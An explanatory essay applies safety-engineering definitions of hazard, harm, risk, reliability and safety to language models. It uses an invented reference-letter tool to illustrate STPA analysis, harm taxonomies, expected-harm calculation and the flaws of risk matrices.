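# Hazard, harm, risk, reliability and safety in language models, and why a reliable system can be unsafe

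## Five terms and the engineering practice they come from

Hazard, harm, risk, reliability and safety are terms from safety engineering, which tries to prevent machines and industrial processes from hurting people. Engineers give each term a distinct meaning, but writers on large language models (programs trained on large amounts of text to generate text) use them more loosely. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) complains that the AI literature often treats "hazard" and "risk" as synonyms, and that many AI researchers say "safety" when they mean that a system does what its makers intended.

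Suppose a large company has a tool that drafts 200,000 reference letters a year for its employees. (The example and all its figures are invented.) A manager types a few notes about the employee. Software looks up the employee's name, job title and dates of employment in the personnel records and passes everything to a language model, which writes the letter. The manager reads and signs it. The company has written a specification, which states what the tool must do and is used to judge whether it has succeeded or failed. Each letter must fill one page, use correct English and the house format, get the name, title and dates right, and cover the points in the manager's notes.

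Suppose two engineers, a woman and a man, ask for reference letters, and their manager supplies near-identical notes for both. Her letter dwells on how warm and helpful she is, while his is about technical judgement. This stereotyped wording is a hazard as soon as it is written, even if nobody reads the letter. If a recruiter reads it, pictures a pleasant assistant and hires someone else, the lost job is a harm. The risk is how likely such a letter is to lose someone a job, combined with how bad that loss would be. The company could estimate this risk before any harm occurs.

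Reliability is how often the letters come out as specified. If 199,800 of a year's 200,000 letters do (both figures are invented), the tool is about 99.9 per cent reliable per letter. The woman's letter counts as a success because it has the right name, the right dates and every point in the notes. The tool is safe if the risk to the people in the letters is low enough to tolerate.

### The definitions and their sources

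Four of the five definitions come from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission wrote it to show the committees that draft their standards how to write about safety. The definition of reliability comes from software engineering. Lyu's *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a handbook on software reliability, takes it from the American National Standards Institute.

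| Term | Working definition | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A condition or behaviour that could lead to harm, whether or not harm follows | ISO/IEC: a potential source of harm |
| Harm | The injury, loss or disadvantage that someone actually suffers | ISO/IEC, widened from damage to health, property or the environment |
| Risk | The probability that a harm occurs, combined with its severity | ISO/IEC, almost unchanged |
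| Reliability | The probability that a system meets its specification over a stated period or number of uses, under stated conditions | Lyu: the probability of failure-free operation for a specified time in a specified environment |
| Safety | The state in which a system, in its setting, poses no risk of harm above the tolerable level | ISO/IEC: freedom from risk that is not tolerable |

The wider sense of "harm" needs some defence. Read strictly, Guide 51 would not count the woman's lost job in the example as harm, because it is not damage to health, property or the environment. But safety engineers have often counted more than the guide does. Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at MIT, includes the loss of a mission among the things her field tries to prevent. Her *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (2003) describes how people in the chemical industry use the term "loss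 prevention", which comes from insurance, and include third-party claims and lost production among the losses. A British regulator, the Office for Product Safety and Standards, compiled its *Risk Lexicon* because several definitions of risk, hazard and harm were in circulation.

This definition of safety includes a threshold, the tolerable risk, which is the level of risk that those entitled to decide accept in a given setting. ISO/IEC call it a misunderstanding to think that "safe" means protected from every hazard, since every product carries some risk. They prefer to avoid the adjective where possible and to write "protective helmet", for instance, instead of "safety helmet". They tie the tolerable risk to the current values of society and want it reviewed when new technology makes a lower risk affordable. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about the letter tool and still disagree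 about whether it is safe, because one would accept a risk that the other would not. Some computer scientists use a different threshold. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences, and one lost job would probably not count as catastrophic.

To measure reliability, one must specify what counts as a failure, over how long, and in what environment. Lyu allows the "time" to be a number of runs or transactions, which suits a tool that works letter by letter. In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) similarly count future tasks. The environment matters because almost anything will break if conditions are bad enough. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson describes a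 driver who brakes too late and hits the car in front. We would not say the brakes failed, because they worked reliably and the driver needed more than their designers had promised.

### Failures and what causes them

A failure is an occasion when a system does not do what its specification requires. Leveson points out in *Engineering a Safer World* that a system with no requirements, written or assumed, cannot fail, since any behaviour is acceptable.

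Some authors use "failure" more widely. Avižienis and colleagues also include cases where a system meets its specification but the specification poorly described what the system was for. Lyu includes unexpected behaviour that a user notices. The wide sense is practical, as customers rarely care whether the system or its specification was wrong. But it makes the relation between reliability and safety very hard to discuss. Anyone could call the stereotyped letter a failure after the event, on the ground that the specification should have ruled it out, and an unsafe tool would then be unreliable by definition. The narrow sense leaves open whether an unsafe tool is also unreliable.

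Engineers trace failures back through errors and faults, but they use these terms inconsistently. For Avižienis and colleagues, a fault causes an error, which is a wrong internal state, and a failure follows if that state reaches the user. Khlaaf, following a joint vocabulary standard of ISO, IEC and the engineering association IEEE, uses "error" for human slips as well as for wrong states, and a fault is then what the human error leaves in the software. An error can therefore come before or after a fault, depending on the source. Lyu recognises both meanings and recommends the word "mistake" for the human one, which removes the ambiguity.

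In the letter tool, a programmer might make the mistake of assuming that everybody joins the company only once. The resulting fault is a line of code that always fetches the first start date on file. It has no effect for years, until someone who left and came back asks for a letter. The program then holds a wrong date, which is an error. The error becomes a failure only if the manager signs without noticing the wrong date and the letter goes out.

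Or at least it is a failure of the system. The language model is one component of the system, which also includes the surrounding software, the users, the procedures and the setting. Avižienis and colleagues add that every component is itself a system with its own components, down to the level where further detail is no longer of interest, so people can sincerely disagree about where "the system" ends. A wrong date that the manager catches is a failure if the system is only the drafting software, but not if the system includes the manager.

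The choice matters even more for safety. Leveson's *An Introduction to System Safety* gives the example of a valve in a spacecraft. An engineer can work out the valve's reliability from its specification and operating conditions, but the phrase "safety of the valve" is meaningless until someone explains what the valve is connected to. A company that tests a language model with no particular use in mind is in much the same position as the valve's maker.

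### Why engineers needed separate words

Most of this practice dates from the decades after the Second World War. According to Leveson's white paper, nuclear power, civil aviation, the chemical industry and the American military each developed their own approach to safety because they had different problems. Engineers in civil aviation and nuclear power concentrated on component failures. Aircraft makers trace each hazard to particular components and give every component a reliability target, so that the aircraft as a whole stays within the regulator's limit on failures. Leveson thinks this works well for them largely because aircraft designs change slowly, so the lessons of one accident still apply to the next aircraft. Reliability engineering developed out of military electronics in the same period. It makes breakdowns rarer by running spare units in parallel, designing with generous margins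 and replacing parts on a schedule.

Between 1952 and 1966 the US Air Force lost 7,715 aircraft, and 8,547 people died. The Air Force mostly blamed the pilots, but pilot error could not explain why the ballistic missiles it later built also exploded. Within 18 months of entering service, four of the 71 Atlas F missiles had exploded in their silos during tests.

Leveson repeats a story from an Air Force manual about the counterweights for a missile silo's elevator. The engineers who designed them had thought only about raising a fuelled missile to the surface to fire it. They had not considered that after an exercise the missile would have to come back down, still full of fuel. On the first attempt to lower one, the drive mechanism held until the last five feet. Then the missile dropped, and the accident widened the silo from 40 feet across to about 100. More dependable counterweights would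 not have helped, because the engineers had not designed them for lowering a fuelled missile.

Investigators traced a large share of the early missile losses to design, operations and management. Each engineer was responsible for his own component, and problems in how the components worked together had gone unnoticed. In 1962 the Air Force published the first military specification for what people now call system safety. In 1969 the Department of Defense issued a standard, MIL-STD-882, and made a safety programme compulsory for everything it bought. System safety engineers start from the hazards and work out how each could come about. This is different from reducing a failure rate, because a hazard can arise even when no part has broken.

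Software made the difference more obvious. Programs don't wear out as metal does. IEEE's *Software Reliability* explains that when a program fails, a particular input or condition has triggered a fault that was in the code from the time it was written. Installing a fresh copy doesn't help, because every copy has the same fault.

An accident can also happen when the program has no fault. *Safety requirements*, a chapter of the textbook Software Engineering, describes an accident at Warsaw airport in which the braking system of an Airbus failed. The inquiry found that the braking software had done what its specification required. The people who wrote the specification had not allowed for the rare situation that arose.

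Leveson believes that flawed requirements are nearly always the cause of software-related accidents. In a column for the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, she writes that she has seen hundreds of these accidents in 40 years, and that none came from a botched implementation of correct, complete and safe requirements. Few people have read as many accident reports, so her view deserves weight. But her claim is easier to defend than it looks, because almost any accident will reveal something that the requirements could have ruled out, which makes them incomplete. Lyu, however, blames software errors for the deaths of several patients whom the Therac-25 radiation machine treated in 1985 and 1986. Flawed requirements are a common cause of software accidents, and perhaps the most common, but the evidence that they are nearly always the cause is one expert's reading of the cases.

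Several of the companies that build the most capable AI models have borrowed the safety case from this tradition. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the AI versions rest mainly on evidence about the finished model at release, whereas aerospace engineers build the argument from decisions they make throughout development.

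Khlaaf's objection is more basic, because it concerns what anyone is trying to show. Khlaaf gives two requirements for a self-driving car: it should get into the right lane for its next turn, and it should not cross a lane boundary if another road user would then have to speed up, brake or corner at more than two metres per second squared. Only the second is a safety requirement, and writing it required thinking about people outside the car. The letter tool's specification covers page length, format, dates and the manager's notes, and its writers did not have to think about how the letters describe women compared with men.

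Engineers and regulators made the same mistake long before language models existed. Leveson quotes a documentary about a DC-10 airliner that crashed near Paris after a baggage door failed. The interviewer asked the head of the American aviation regulator how he could still consider the door safe, and he replied, "Of course it is safe, we certified it." A certificate records that a design has met a set of requirements, but a system can do everything its specification requires and still be unsafe.

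## Hazards and harms when the product is text

A language model's text usually harms people only when someone reads it. Suppose a chatbot tells a patient to take ten times the right dose of a painkiller. She reads the answer, believes it, takes the tablets and damages her liver. The path to the injury has four parts: an output, a reader, a belief or action, and a consequence.

People can interrupt the path at each step. The developers can train the model to give correct doses, or add a filter that stops a wrong answer before the patient reads it. A warning beside the answer may persuade her not to believe it. A pharmacist can refuse to sell her that many tablets, and if she takes them anyway, a hospital may save her liver. The developers can rely less on these later safeguards, because the pharmacist and the doctors don't work for them and may not learn of the mistake in time.

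Some safety tests pass a response if it includes something that could stop it from leading to harm. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark, or standard test, from the non-profit association MLCommons. The benchmark's annotators pass medical advice that carries a suitable disclaimer, whether or not the advice is accurate. An answer that gives the wrong dose could therefore pass because it tells the patient to ask a doctor.

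In the invented example of the letter tool, the recruiter reads the letter, but the woman is harmed because she loses the job. The manager who signs the letter is best placed to prevent the harm, but only if he notices the wording. If he doesn't, the recruiter could still prevent it by interviewing both candidates.

In *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (2023), Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues list five groups that a model's text might harm: the company that provides the model, the model's developers, readers, whoever publishes the text, and outsiders it describes. They consider the outsiders particularly vulnerable because these people have no say in the process and may not know that the text exists.

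Derczynski and colleagues propose that anyone who assesses a model work from risk cards, which are short documents on one risk each. A card records who could be harmed and how, gives sample prompts and outputs, and lists what has to happen before the text does harm. For a chatbot that reveals its confidential instructions, the instructions must be genuine, and an outsider must recognise and use them. The card for hate speech lists far fewer conditions. The publisher is at legal risk only after publishing the text without disowning it, but Derczynski and colleagues regard the harm to readers and to the group under attack as intrinsic to the text.

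They also think that negative stereotypes about real people can harm someone who merely reads them. If so, the woman's letter can lead to a lost job, and it can also harm her, or another woman, who reads it and sees that it praises her for being pleasant where it would have praised a man for being able. A fair interview might prevent the lost job, but it wouldn't prevent the harm from reading the letter.

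### The same behaviour in different uses

The likelihood of the later steps depends on what people use the text for. Derczynski and colleagues give the example of false statements, which may carry a high risk when someone asks a model for political information and a low one in creative writing. Suppose a model tells a voter that the polls close at six when they close at ten. The voter may decide it is too late and stay at home. If the model writes the same sentence in a detective novel, the reader has no reason to act on it.

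No single test can therefore measure a model's risk in every use. Assessors who use the cards first consider who will use the application, what those users expect, how public the text will be and what they will do with it, and then choose the cards that fit. The sentence "She is warm and helpful" does little damage in a birthday message, but it can do more in a reference letter because the recruiter relies on it to decide whom to hire.

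People can also use the text differently after the model has written it. Somebody might post a screenshot of the novel's sentence, and a voter might take it for news. The risk from fiction stays low only while readers know they are reading fiction.

### Four meanings of "hazard"

Most of these writers agree that a hazard is a potential source of harm, but they apply the word to different stages in how harm comes about. Derczynski and colleagues use it for something a model does. In the letter tool, the hazard would be the model's tendency to describe women by their warmth and men by their judgement, and the woman's letter would be one instance. Testers can check for this tendency by submitting the same notes under a woman's name and a man's, but they wouldn't learn from this that managers sign the letters unread.

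Safety engineers who use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding hazards in complex systems, use "hazard" to mean a state of the whole system. *E-LENS* (2025), a paper on checking AI systems against ethical requirements, distinguishes a hazardous state, in which a loss could follow but has not yet occurred, from a state in which a loss has occurred. The company is in a hazardous state whenever it sends out letters that describe equally good employees differently because of their sex. A single stereotyped letter is evidence of that state. This definition covers the manager and the personnel department, but it does not measure how often the letters are stereotyped. According to *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), which compares STPA with an older method for analysing failures, STPA does not focus on reliability, failures or the likelihood of a risk.

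Ghosh and colleagues treat a hazard as a category of content. They list twelve, including violent crimes, privacy, defamation and hate, and annotators decide whether a response breaks the rules for any of them. The woman's letter would almost certainly pass, because the nearest category, hate, covers responses that demean or dehumanise people for their sensitive personal characteristics, and the letter only praises her. A list of categories makes it easy to compare many models on the same terms, but annotators judge one response at a time, and the stereotype in her letter shows only when someone compares it with the man's. Ghosh and colleagues mention bias as a possible addition to the benchmark and acknowledge that they did not develop their categories to assess the risk of actual harm.

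The fourth term is "risk source", which ISO defines as an element that can give rise to risk, alone or in combination with others. In *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues adopt this definition for a catalogue meant to support the European Union's AI Act. Their risk sources include technical faults, things people do or fail to do, and safeguards that work badly. The woman's letter could have several, such as old references in the training data that praise women for kindness, a manager in a hurry, and a bias check that nobody has tried on letters. The term is useful for tracing causes, but almost anything that contributes to the harm qualifies, so a list of risk sources can become very long without showing which of them matter.

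These authors also disagree on how "risk source" relates to "hazard". Gipiškis and colleagues note that other standards use "hazard" for essentially the same concept, and they have no strong opinion about which word to use. In *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026), Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues treat hazards and threats as two types of risk source. They also separate a consequence, the direct outcome for someone's objectives, from an impact, the effect on people or the environment. A complaint against the company would be a consequence of the letter, and the woman's lost job would be an impact. They make this distinction because ISO's documents describe risk from the organisation's point of view, while the AI Act is about the people affected.

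These differences can change what an assessment concludes. One team could run the MLCommons benchmark on the letter tool's model and report no hazard, while another could analyse the company with STPA and find one. Neither would have made a mistake. The working definition of a hazard, a condition or behaviour that could lead to harm, covers both the model's tendency and the state of the company. A content category is better treated as a label for sorting some of the hazards. "Risk source" is a useful term for earlier causes, as long as it isn't confused with "hazard".

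### Hazard analysis with STPA

Leveson developed STPA with John Thomas. In *From Silos to Systems* (2024), Rismani, Dobbe and Moon summarise its four steps and try them on three AI systems. The letter tool can show how the steps work.

The analysts first list the losses, which are the ways something people value could suffer. For the letter tool, these might be an employee missing out on a job, lower standing for women in the trade and damage to the company's reputation. The analysts then draw a boundary around what the designers can control, which here includes the company's letters but not the recruiters who read them. The hazards are states inside the boundary that could lead to a loss, so "the company sends out stereotyped letters" would count but "recruiters are biased" would not.

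In the second step they draw a control diagram, which shows who or what controls each part of the system, through which actions, and with what feedback. The personnel department sets the model's instructions. The manager controls each letter through notes, edits and a signature, and his feedback is the draft on the screen. The personnel department gets no feedback about wording, which is easy to miss without the diagram.

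The third step is to find unsafe control actions. An action can be unsafe because someone takes it, fails to take it, takes it too early or too late, or continues it for too long or stops too soon. The manager might sign a stereotyped letter. The personnel department might never compare the letters, might compare them only after they have gone out, or might check for one month and then stop. Any of these could leave the company in the hazardous state, even if the software works perfectly.

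Finally, the analysts write loss scenarios that explain how each unsafe action could happen. The manager might believe that the supplier has tested the model for bias, or he might see only one letter at a time and have nothing to compare it with. The analysts use these scenarios to set safety requirements. For this tool, one requirement might be that somebody compares men's and women's letters every month.

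Of the cases Rismani and colleagues studied, the closest to the letter tool is a text-to-image model, which produces a picture from a written description. Artists use such models to make storyboards, which are sequences of sketches used to plan a video. The lead author interviewed eight people and held a workshop with 15, including developers of these models and artists who use them. The team then listed six losses: creativity, diversity, accessibility, efficiency, quality and reputation. A traditional safety analysis might have ended at this point because none of these losses is an injury.

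They found a boundary around "use of the tool" too vague to show who could control what, because people can use a general image tool for almost anything. Instead, they drew one of their three boundaries around making and distributing a particular storyboard. Within it, people can control the spread of false or harmful content through the words the artist types, the filters on prompts and images, and the decision to publish. The other two boundaries covered data collection and model development.

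One unsafe action was setting a filter's threshold badly, which let harmful images through. Another began when developers received incomplete safety requirements or had no time to meet them before a deadline. The loss scenarios often involved organisational problems. For example, the team that builds a model may use images that other people collected years earlier and have no way to report problems to them. An analyst may have too little time to review the data before the launch.

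Across their three cases, Rismani and colleagues found that the steps worked for AI but needed adapting, and published the adapted version as a guideline called PHASE. One change concerns who is in control. If a hospital requires its doctors to follow an AI system's alerts, the system controls the doctors, whatever its designers intended. They also added loss scenarios in which a model changes through retraining, updates or wider use, and the safeguards do not keep up. Older analyses had little need for these because they covered systems with fixed capabilities.

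The study is good evidence that people can apply STPA to a generative model. It is much weaker evidence that STPA finds hazards other methods would miss, because one person did the analyses and checked the results against experts and existing literature. The method also depends heavily on its first step, listing the losses. If the analysts for the letter tool did not count the portrayal of women as a loss, no later step would lead them to it. The authors accept that PHASE can't make the list complete, but they argue that writing it down makes an omission easier to challenge.

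### Kinds of harm

Analysts could take their list of losses from existing work on the harms of software. In *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022), Shelby, Rismani and colleagues reviewed 172 articles and frameworks and sorted the harms in them into five kinds. The first two examples in the table come from that paper, and the others come from *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), by Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues.

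| Kind of harm | What happens | Example with a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | A portrayal of a social group reinforces its low standing | The model writes about a woman doctor as if doctors were normally men |
| Allocative | Some groups unfairly lose opportunities or money | The model imitates artists' ideas without breaching copyright, and their income falls |
| Quality of service | A system works worse for some groups | A product built on the model performs poorly for people from one social group |
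| Interpersonal | People lose privacy, control or well-being, or relations between them suffer | The model reveals private information from its training data |
| Societal | Institutions, shared knowledge, culture or the environment suffer | False text leaves people less well informed and less willing to trust what they read |

One output can do several types of harm. The stereotyped letter does representational harm to women when someone reads it, and allocative harm if a woman then loses a job. Shelby and colleagues found more than one type of harm in about 80 per cent of the works they reviewed, and they warn against treating the types as separate.

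The injury to the patient with the damaged liver is hard to find in this scheme. Physical injury comes under "diminished health and well-being", a subdivision of interpersonal harm, whereas a safety engineer would have put it first. The order reflects the literature under review, which dealt mainly with social inequality. An analyst who relied on these headings alone might spend too little time looking for bodily injury.

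It is harder to say who suffers a representational harm. A recruiter could come to think less of women engineers without any woman noticing. Shelby and colleagues define harms as adverse lived experiences, which suggests that somebody has to experience them, but this still seems to be a harm, since women are worse off even if none of them can say why. A letter that nobody has read is still only a hazard, because it has changed no one's opinion.

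### Harm is not a kind of risk

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) defines harm in a way that removes this distinction. It uses "risk" for the likelihood that harm will occur, and "harm" for a risk once it has done damage. It attributes both definitions to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

In the OECD paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024), Perset and Aranda write that actual harm is "often expressed as" a risk that materialised into harm. They are describing how others use the term, after a survey of more than 30 frameworks, standards and legal instruments. *Name it to tame it*, an article on the OECD's website, drops the qualification: "Actual harm is a risk that materialised into harm."

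This definition is circular because it uses "harm" to explain harm. Rao and colleagues' version is not circular, but it has another problem. A risk is a probability combined with a severity, and a probability cannot damage anything. If the woman's letter had a one in a thousand chance (an invented figure) of losing her the job, and she lost it, the cause was the letter and how the recruiter interpreted it. The probability describes what someone could reasonably have expected beforehand, and it may have been a good estimate.

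The confusion matters when people compare lists of risks with records of harm. Rao and colleagues collected 2,863 distinct risks from model cards, the documents in which developers describe their models, and compared them with 869 incidents from a public database. They found that developers say little about malicious use and misinformation, although these make up the largest share of the incidents. The comparison is useful for showing what developers overlook, but a developer who writes that a model "may produce biased text" has named a hazard. Counting such entries shows how often developers mention a problem but doesn't measure how likely it is to hurt someone.

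Perset and Aranda define "AI hazard" differently, as an event, circumstance or series of events that could plausibly lead to harm, including near misses. If the recruiter read the stereotyped letter, ignored it and hired the woman anyway, that would be an AI hazard in their sense. This definition suits an organisation that collects incident reports, because events are easier to report than tendencies.

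### Harm that builds up

The patient's overdose is an immediate harm because one answer injured one person, and an investigator could trace the injury to that answer. Many immediate harms can add up to a large total. If ten women each lost a job in one year because of the letter tool (again an invented figure), there would be ten harms, each traceable to a particular letter.

Other harms build up across many outputs. Suppose each letter about a woman makes her sound only slightly warmer and slightly less capable than a man with the same record. No recruiter rejects anyone because of one letter, but after reading hundreds of them, recruiters may expect less of women engineers in general, including women who never worked for the company. Shelby and colleagues describe societal harms in these terms, as indirect effects that need not arise from any one incident. Derczynski and colleagues mention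 a deliberate version, in which someone posts many invented comments to make an opinion look popular, although one such comment would have almost no effect.

The definitions can cover harm that accumulates. Perset and Aranda refer to a "series of events" partly because small incidents can add up to a serious one. Testing for cumulative harm is harder. Ghosh and colleagues judge one prompt and one response at a time, and their benchmark excludes the cumulative effects of repeated interactions.

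A harm that builds up is also hard to interrupt near the end of the path. The manager could carefully read every letter he signs and find nothing wrong, because a slight difference in warmth is invisible in one letter. The recruiter sees more letters but cannot know how capable the women actually are. The personnel department could find the pattern by comparing a year's letters for men and women with similar notes, but only if someone had assigned it that task.

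## Risk as probability times severity

A company needs to know how likely each possible harm is and how bad it would be before it can tell which one to deal with first.

The European Union's AI Act defines "risk" as the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm (European Commission, *Article 3*, online copy). The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change this definition, as shown in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines risk almost identically, as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm.

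Neither definition specifies how to combine probability and severity, and the Act leaves open what counts as harm. Article 3 originally defined 68 terms, but "harm" was not one of them. It does class a breach of the laws that protect fundamental rights as a "serious incident", alongside deaths and serious harm to property, so the Act is meant to cover more than physical injury. Losing a job through sex discrimination would plausibly be covered.

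By contrast, ISO's vocabulary of risk management defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, whether good or bad. If the objectives are the company's, the letter tool's risk could include the hours managers save by not writing letters as well as the lost jobs. The Act's definition covers only harm, so a benefit to the company can't reduce the risk figure for the people in the letters.

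### Expected harm

The usual way to combine probability and severity is to multiply them. An assessor does this for each possible harm and adds up the results:

Risk = (p₁ × s₁) + (p₂ × s₂) + (p₃ × s₃) + …

Here p₁ is the probability of the first harm, s₁ is its severity, and so on for the other harms. The sum is the expected value of the harm, or expected harm.

*Definitions and Terminology*, a chapter for safety engineers, traces the idea to Abraham de Moivre, a mathematician who studied games of chance and presented his paper *De Mensura Sortis* to the Royal Society in 1711. Suppose a gambler stakes 60 guineas on a game that he has a one in six chance of losing (both figures are invented). His risk is one sixth of 60 guineas, or 10 guineas. He loses either 60 guineas or nothing in any one game, but over many games his losses will average 10 guineas per game. People in finance and commerce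 still use de Moivre's definition.

In *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, Gutfraind and Bier (2025) write the same sum with frequencies, multiplying the number of times an event happens each year by the consequence each time. This version suits harms that can happen more than once, because a frequency, unlike a probability, can be greater than one. For example, a letter tool could cause twenty people to lose a job in the same year.

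### The letter tool's expected harm

The company can estimate the number of lost jobs by breaking the path from letter to harm into steps. The figures in this table are invented.

| Step | Share that reaches it | Letters a year |
|---|---|---|
| The tool drafts a letter | All | 200,000 |
| The letter has stereotyped wording | 2 per cent | 4,000 |
| A hiring panel reads it | Half of those | 2,000 |
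| The wording changes the panel's decision and costs the candidate the job | 1 per cent of those | 20 |

The probability that any one letter leads to someone losing a job is the product of the three shares, 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. Over 200,000 letters, that makes an average of 20 lost jobs a year. If the losses were independent of each other, the number would be between 11 and 29 in nearly every year.

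The 2 per cent is a hazard rate, because it measures only how often the tool writes a hazardous letter. It doesn't depend on whether anyone reads the letters. If every panel started to read them, the expected loss would double to 40 jobs, but the hazard rate would still be 2 per cent. The rate doesn't depend on the severity of the harm either. If the company used the same model for birthday messages and the same share had stereotyped wording, the hazard rate would be the same, but nobody would lose a job. A developer who announces that 2 per cent of a model's outputs are biased has therefore given only one of the factors needed to calculate the risk.

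Lowering the hazard rate usually lowers the risk, but not always in proportion. Suppose the company installs a filter that removes half of the stereotyped letters. If it catches only the crudest ones, which panels would have ignored anyway, the hazard rate falls to 1 per cent but almost as many women lose jobs as before.

Each share must also apply to the letters that reached the previous step. Panels may read half of all letters but every letter for engineering posts. If the stereotyped letters are mostly about women applying for those posts, the right figure for that step is close to 100 per cent, and the expected loss is close to 40 jobs. Multiplying overall averages is correct only if the steps are unrelated. *Definitions and Terminology* warns that engineers' usual methods approximate the true expected value only under independence assumptions that are often unrealistic.

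The company could measure the hazard rate by checking a sample of its own letters, and it could ask other employers how often their panels read references. The third share is much harder to measure, because someone would have to show panels matched applications that differ only in the wording of the letter, and would need thousands of them to detect a change in one decision in a hundred. If each of the three shares could be half or double the estimate, the expected loss could be from 2.5 to 160 jobs a year.

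The company might point out that its managers wrote stereotyped letters long before it bought the tool. Bengio and colleagues use the term "marginal risk" for the risk that releasing a model adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. If managers working alone would have used such wording in 3 per cent of letters (an invented figure), the same calculation gives 30 lost jobs, ten more than with the tool. This would be a good argument against going back to the old way of writing letters, but it wouldn't justify leaving the tool as it is.

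So far, the calculation counts only lost jobs and weights them equally. A fuller one would give more weight to a year without work than to a week, and would include other harms, such as the harm to women who read how the letters portray them. The formula can add these harms up only if they have a common unit. Cost-benefit analysts often convert everything to money, for example by asking how much people would pay to avoid a harm. *Definitions and Terminology* allows an assessor to keep the harms in separate units instead, and gives an invented list that includes $30 million of property damage, ten human deaths and three extinct species. The letter tool's risk could likewise be listed as 20 lost jobs and some number of women who think less of themselves, without anyone having to decide how many of these women equal one lost job. Such a list represents the harms more honestly than a single sum,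 but it is harder to use when the company has to choose between two remedies.

### Severity and likelihood categories

Safety engineers often lack figures as detailed as these, so they sort hazards into categories. The best-known scheme comes from the US Department of Defense's system safety standard. The 2012 version, *MIL-STD-882E*, raised the dollar losses that separate the severity levels and added a probability level called "Eliminated".

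Khlaaf adapts this scheme to AI models. There are four categories of severity:

| Category | What it covers, in short |
|---|---|
| 1. Catastrophic | Death, permanent total disability, the loss of a major system or asset, or irreversible environmental damage |
| 2. Critical | Discrimination, incitement, manipulation or radicalisation that may lead to mental or physical harm, or an error with serious consequences for many people |
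| 3. Major | Injury to a few people, or an error with serious consequences for them |
| 4. Minor | Injury or error with no long-term harm |

The five levels of likelihood are frequent, probable, occasional, remote and improbable, lettered A to E. A hazard's rating combines its severity number and likelihood letter. For example, Khlaaf rates a skin cancer classifier 2B (critical and probable) when its training data did not properly represent some groups and doctors use it on patients who aren't white. Assessors rate the hazard again after each safety measure and continue until no undesirable risk remains.

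Khlaaf also rates the case of a language model producing biased text that disproportionately harms or benefits different groups. The severity is "critical" and the likelihood is "occasional", which here means between one in 1,000 and one in ten.

This example combines the likelihood of the hazard with the severity of the harm. In the letter tool, 2 per cent of letters are stereotyped, which is well within "occasional", but only one letter in 10,000 leads to a lost job, which is well below it. An assessor who combines the frequency of the wording with the severity of the lost job will overstate the risk, because the rating leaves out the steps between them. Khlaaf offers the table as an informal illustration and leaves the estimation of likelihood to further research, so it would be unfair to treat the rating as a measurement. But other assessors could easily combine the two in the same way,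 since hazard rates are much easier to obtain than probabilities of harm.

The categories also depend on what the assessor counts. *Mishap Risk Management Process Probability Categories*, a table from a US Army base, gives likelihoods over the whole life of an item or activity. An event is "frequent" if its probability is above one in ten, and "likely" if it is between one in 100 and one in ten. A probability of 2 per cent is therefore "likely" for the Army base but "occasional" for Khlaaf. If the "activity" is a year's use of the letter tool, somebody will almost certainly lose a job, so a harm that is rare per letter becomes "frequent".

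Severity has the same problem. One lost job affects one person, which suggests "major", while twenty lost jobs a year might be enough for "critical". Assessors who choose "critical" because there are so many letters, and a high likelihood for the same reason, count the letters twice.

### How scores put hazards in the wrong order

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other, and a rating in each cell. Many organisations number the categories and multiply the two numbers to get the rating. This resembles the formula for expected harm, but it can rank hazards in the wrong order.

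Suppose a probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 scores 2 and anything higher scores 3, while a loss of 10 to 1,000 scores 2 for severity. The unit of loss doesn't matter. Here are two invented hazards:

| | Probability | Loss | Score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard A | 0.0099 | 900 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 8.91 |
| Hazard B | 0.011 | 11 | 3 × 2 = 6 | 0.121 |

A company that followed the scores would deal with B first, although A's expected loss is about 74 times as large. B scores higher because its probability, though almost equal to A's, falls in a higher category. The scores don't reflect the large difference in losses because both losses fall in the same category.

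One problem is that the scores only rank the categories. A category numbered 3 comes after one numbered 2, but it isn't one and a half times as likely, so the product of two scores has no clear meaning. An organisation can do better by making every category span a factor of ten and adding the scores instead of multiplying them. The smaller of two risks can still get the higher total, but only when the larger is less than ten times its size. Two hazards with the same total can differ in risk by a factor of almost 100.

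In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), Louis Anthony Cox showed that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously rank only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than a tenth. The ranking can be worse than random when more severe harms tend to be less likely, a common pattern that hazards A and B follow.

A risk matrix can still separate a hazard that is frequent and deadly from one that is rare and trivial, but it is no use for ranking hazards in neighbouring cells. People who fill one in together may also find that they disagree. When someone already has estimates, such as a probability of 0.0099 and a severity of 900, converting them to scores only loses information.

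Some organisations multiply by a third factor. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) reviewed the documents in which twelve AI companies describe how they manage catastrophic risks. The chipmaker NVIDIA's document defined risk as "likelihood x severity x observability". Engineers have used a similar score for decades in failure modes and effects analysis, in which they list the ways each part of a system could fail and multiply ratings for severity, frequency and how hard the failure is to detect.

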